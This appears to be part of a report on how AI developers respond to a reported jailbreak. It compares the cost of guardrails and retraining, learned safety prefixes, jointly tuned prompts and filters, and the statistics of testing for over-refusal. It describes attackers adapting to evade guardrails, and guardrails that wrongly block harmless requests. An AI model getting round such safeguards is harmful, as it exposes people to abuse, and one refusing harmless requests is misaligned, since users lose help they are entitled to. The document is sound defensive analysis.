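| Guardrail, retraining, then a looser guardrail | $332,000 | $414,000 | $660,000 | $1,070,000 |

Each plan is cheapest in one column. At 10 cents, the developer should keep the guardrail without retraining. From about 12 cents, it should retrain and loosen the guardrail, and from about 36 cents, it should retrain and then remove the guardrail. Above 90 cents, retraining alone is cheapest, even though attackers can use the jailbreak freely for six weeks.

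The severity of the jailbreak changes the result just as much. If each harmful use causes $5 of damage, the guardrail prevents $19,000 of harm in its 40 days, which is less than it costs to build. At $10,000 of damage per use, retraining alone is cheaper only if each blocked request costs more than about $95.

The model assumes that attackers don't adapt, so it overstates the guardrail's benefit. If they learned to evade the guardrail after ten days and it then stopped only 60% of harmful uses, there would be 200 + 50 + 1,200 = 1,450 harmful uses before day 42 instead of 400. This is still about a third of the number without a guardrail.

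A developer can't sensibly put a price on help with a weapon that might kill thousands of people. In such cases it makes more sense to set a limit on acceptable risk and work out how quickly a fix must arrive, as Clymer and colleagues do, and then choose the cheapest plan that meets the deadline. A cost calculation is more useful for everyday abuse, where the developer can estimate most of the numbers from its own records.

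### Learned prefixes

Some fixes steer the main model more directly than a classifier does, without changing its weights. One is the learned prefix that Arif and colleagues proposed for customers who run an older model. It consists of 50 invented tokens, each a list of numbers in the same form as the model's own embeddings. Llama 2 7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so its prefix would contain 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers and take up about 0.4 megabytes at two bytes each.

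They compared the prefix with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices inside the model instead of all its weights.

| Fix for toxic language in Llama 2 7B | Numbers trained | Training time | Extra running time | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, larger version | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24% | 73.1% |
| LoRA, smaller version | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69.2% |
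| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69.2% |

The prefix reduced toxicity almost as much as the larger LoRA version, but it saved only 37 minutes of training. A customer can also avoid LoRA's extra work at run time by merging its matrices into the model's weights. So the prefix's main advantages are that it is small and easy to remove. A customer who dislikes the result can delete the file and get the exact old model back.

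The prefixes against harmful requests also worked about as well as the safer models against attacks that adapted to the model's answers. However, in the main test on harmful requests, the researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select training examples and judge the results, so both may share its blind spots. They measured the fluency of the text, which doesn't show whether the models refused more harmless requests.

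The method needs a safer model to imitate. If a new jailbreak works on every model the developer has, the developer must first train one that resists it. Adding a second prefix can also weaken the first. Without a prefix, Llama 2 produced toxic text for all the toxicity test prompts. A prefix against toxicity cut the share to 43%, but it rose back to 100% when the researchers averaged that prefix with one against gender bias, and to 83% when they used the two one after the other. The best compromise was to train a single prefix first on toxicity and then on bias, with examples of toxicity mixed in, which gave 58%. Their conclusion that "simple concatenation" combines prefixes is therefore too optimistic. A prefix looks better suited to fixing one urgent fault than to handling all the fixes a model needs over a year.

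An API customer can't normally install a prefix, because the API accepts only text. The developer would have to do it.

### Tuning prompts and filters together

API customers can choose their system prompt and filters by testing combinations instead of guessing. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) paired every combination of four short safety instructions for Mistral 7B with each of three filter settings, which made 48 versions. It tested each version on 50 jailbreak prompts, 50 requests for malicious software and 50 harmless requests. The filter added about a tenth of a second to answers that took around eight seconds.

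The measured success rate of jailbreak prompts was 98% without safeguards and mostly stayed around 90% with filters, but the second figure probably overstates how often the filters failed. One filter setting replaces every answer that a classifier scores at 0.5 or above with a refusal, and the same classifier then judges the results, so hardly any should still count as harmful. The jailbreak prompt itself probably raised the classifier's score, so that exchanges still counted as harmful after a refusal had replaced the answer.

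Other results are also unreliable. The "strict" setting replaces only answers that score 0.8 or higher, so it blocks less than the "mild" setting, which starts at 0.5. Yet malicious software requests succeeded 38% of the time with the strict filter alone and 44% with the mild one. That is a difference of three answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. Abdulkadir acknowledges the small samples and the problem of using one classifier as both filter and judge.

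His search method is more useful than the settings it found. Instead of testing all 48 versions in full, he had a program called Optuna try 24 promising ones on 10 prompts of each kind, and then tested the best five on the full sets. This took 1,470 prompts instead of 7,200 and found versions about as good as the best from the full search. Optuna looked for the lowest value of

0.4 × malicious software success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless requests flagged + 0.1 × delay,

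after putting all four on a common scale. These weights count a successful attack four times as heavily as a harmless request flagged as harmful. A company with few attackers and many impatient customers should choose different ones, and should use a separate judge.

### Guardrail first, retraining in the next release

A developer with access to the weights can often use both fixes in turn. It can add a guardrail within days, include examples of the jailbreak in the next planned training run, and loosen the guardrail once the new model resists the jailbreak on its own. The developer needs to test each change separately.

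Before switching on the guardrail, the developer should test it on the reported jailbreak, reworded versions of that jailbreak, and harmless requests that resemble it. The developer can also run the guardrail on real traffic for a day without blocking anything, to see what it would have flagged. If the jailbreak is serious, the developer may have to start blocking at once and study the false positives afterwards.

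The retrained model needs much broader tests, and some of them should run with the guardrail off. Otherwise the guardrail will stop the attacks and hide whether the training worked. The developer should also count negative flips on harmless requests. The tests should include openly harmful requests too, because some of Park and colleagues' fixes made a model answer more of them.

Ordinary safety tests can't replace testing with jailbreak attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under jailbreak attacks than in its normal safety test. A team without its own red team can start with the minimum standard introduced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, all based on public techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026)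 describes an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but a developer needs to see the two results separately before a release.

Small tests miss small regressions. If a model wrongly refuses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of harmless requests before training and *p*<sub>2</sub> afterwards, and each version answers a separate sample of *n* requests, the typical chance error in the difference is

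√[ (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n* ].

Suppose over-refusal doubles from 2% to 4%. With 200 requests, the chance error in the measured change is 1.7 points, almost as large as the change itself, so the developer could easily miss it. With 2,000 requests, the error falls to about 0.5 points, and the developer would very likely detect the rise. Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces the error further.

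A perfect score needs similar caution. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts), and this estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The guardrail may need work when the new model arrives. Besides replacing any probes, the developer should review the system prompt, because a warning that helped the old model may make the new one refuse too much.

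Before loosening the guardrail, the developer can send the new model the requests that the guardrail blocked, and check whether it refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. It can then loosen the guardrail for a small share of users first. Leaving every guardrail in place would block more and more harmless requests. For example, ten guardrails that each wrongly block a different 0.1% of harmless requests will together block 1%. Developers may still be tempted not to loosen them, since a successful attack is more likely to make the news than a blocked homework question.

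### When this order is wrong

If the fault is in a classifier, repairing the classifier may be enough. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, a special guardrail may do more harm than the jailbreak. The developer can instead add examples to the next training run.

A guardrail that takes two days can also be too slow. If one successful jailbreak could lead to a disaster, the developer should restrict access or switch off the affected feature before building the guardrail. Users lose more in the short term, as they did when Fable 5 was unavailable, so this makes sense only when the danger is severe and the evidence is good.

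Before a model's release, the developer may be able to go straight to retraining, because nobody outside is using the jailbreak yet and a patch fine-tune may fit into the time left for testing. Retraining before release matters most for a model with open weights, because the developer can't impose a guardrail on downloaded copies. If the developer can't make the weights resistant in time, and the jailbreak is serious enough, it should delay the release.
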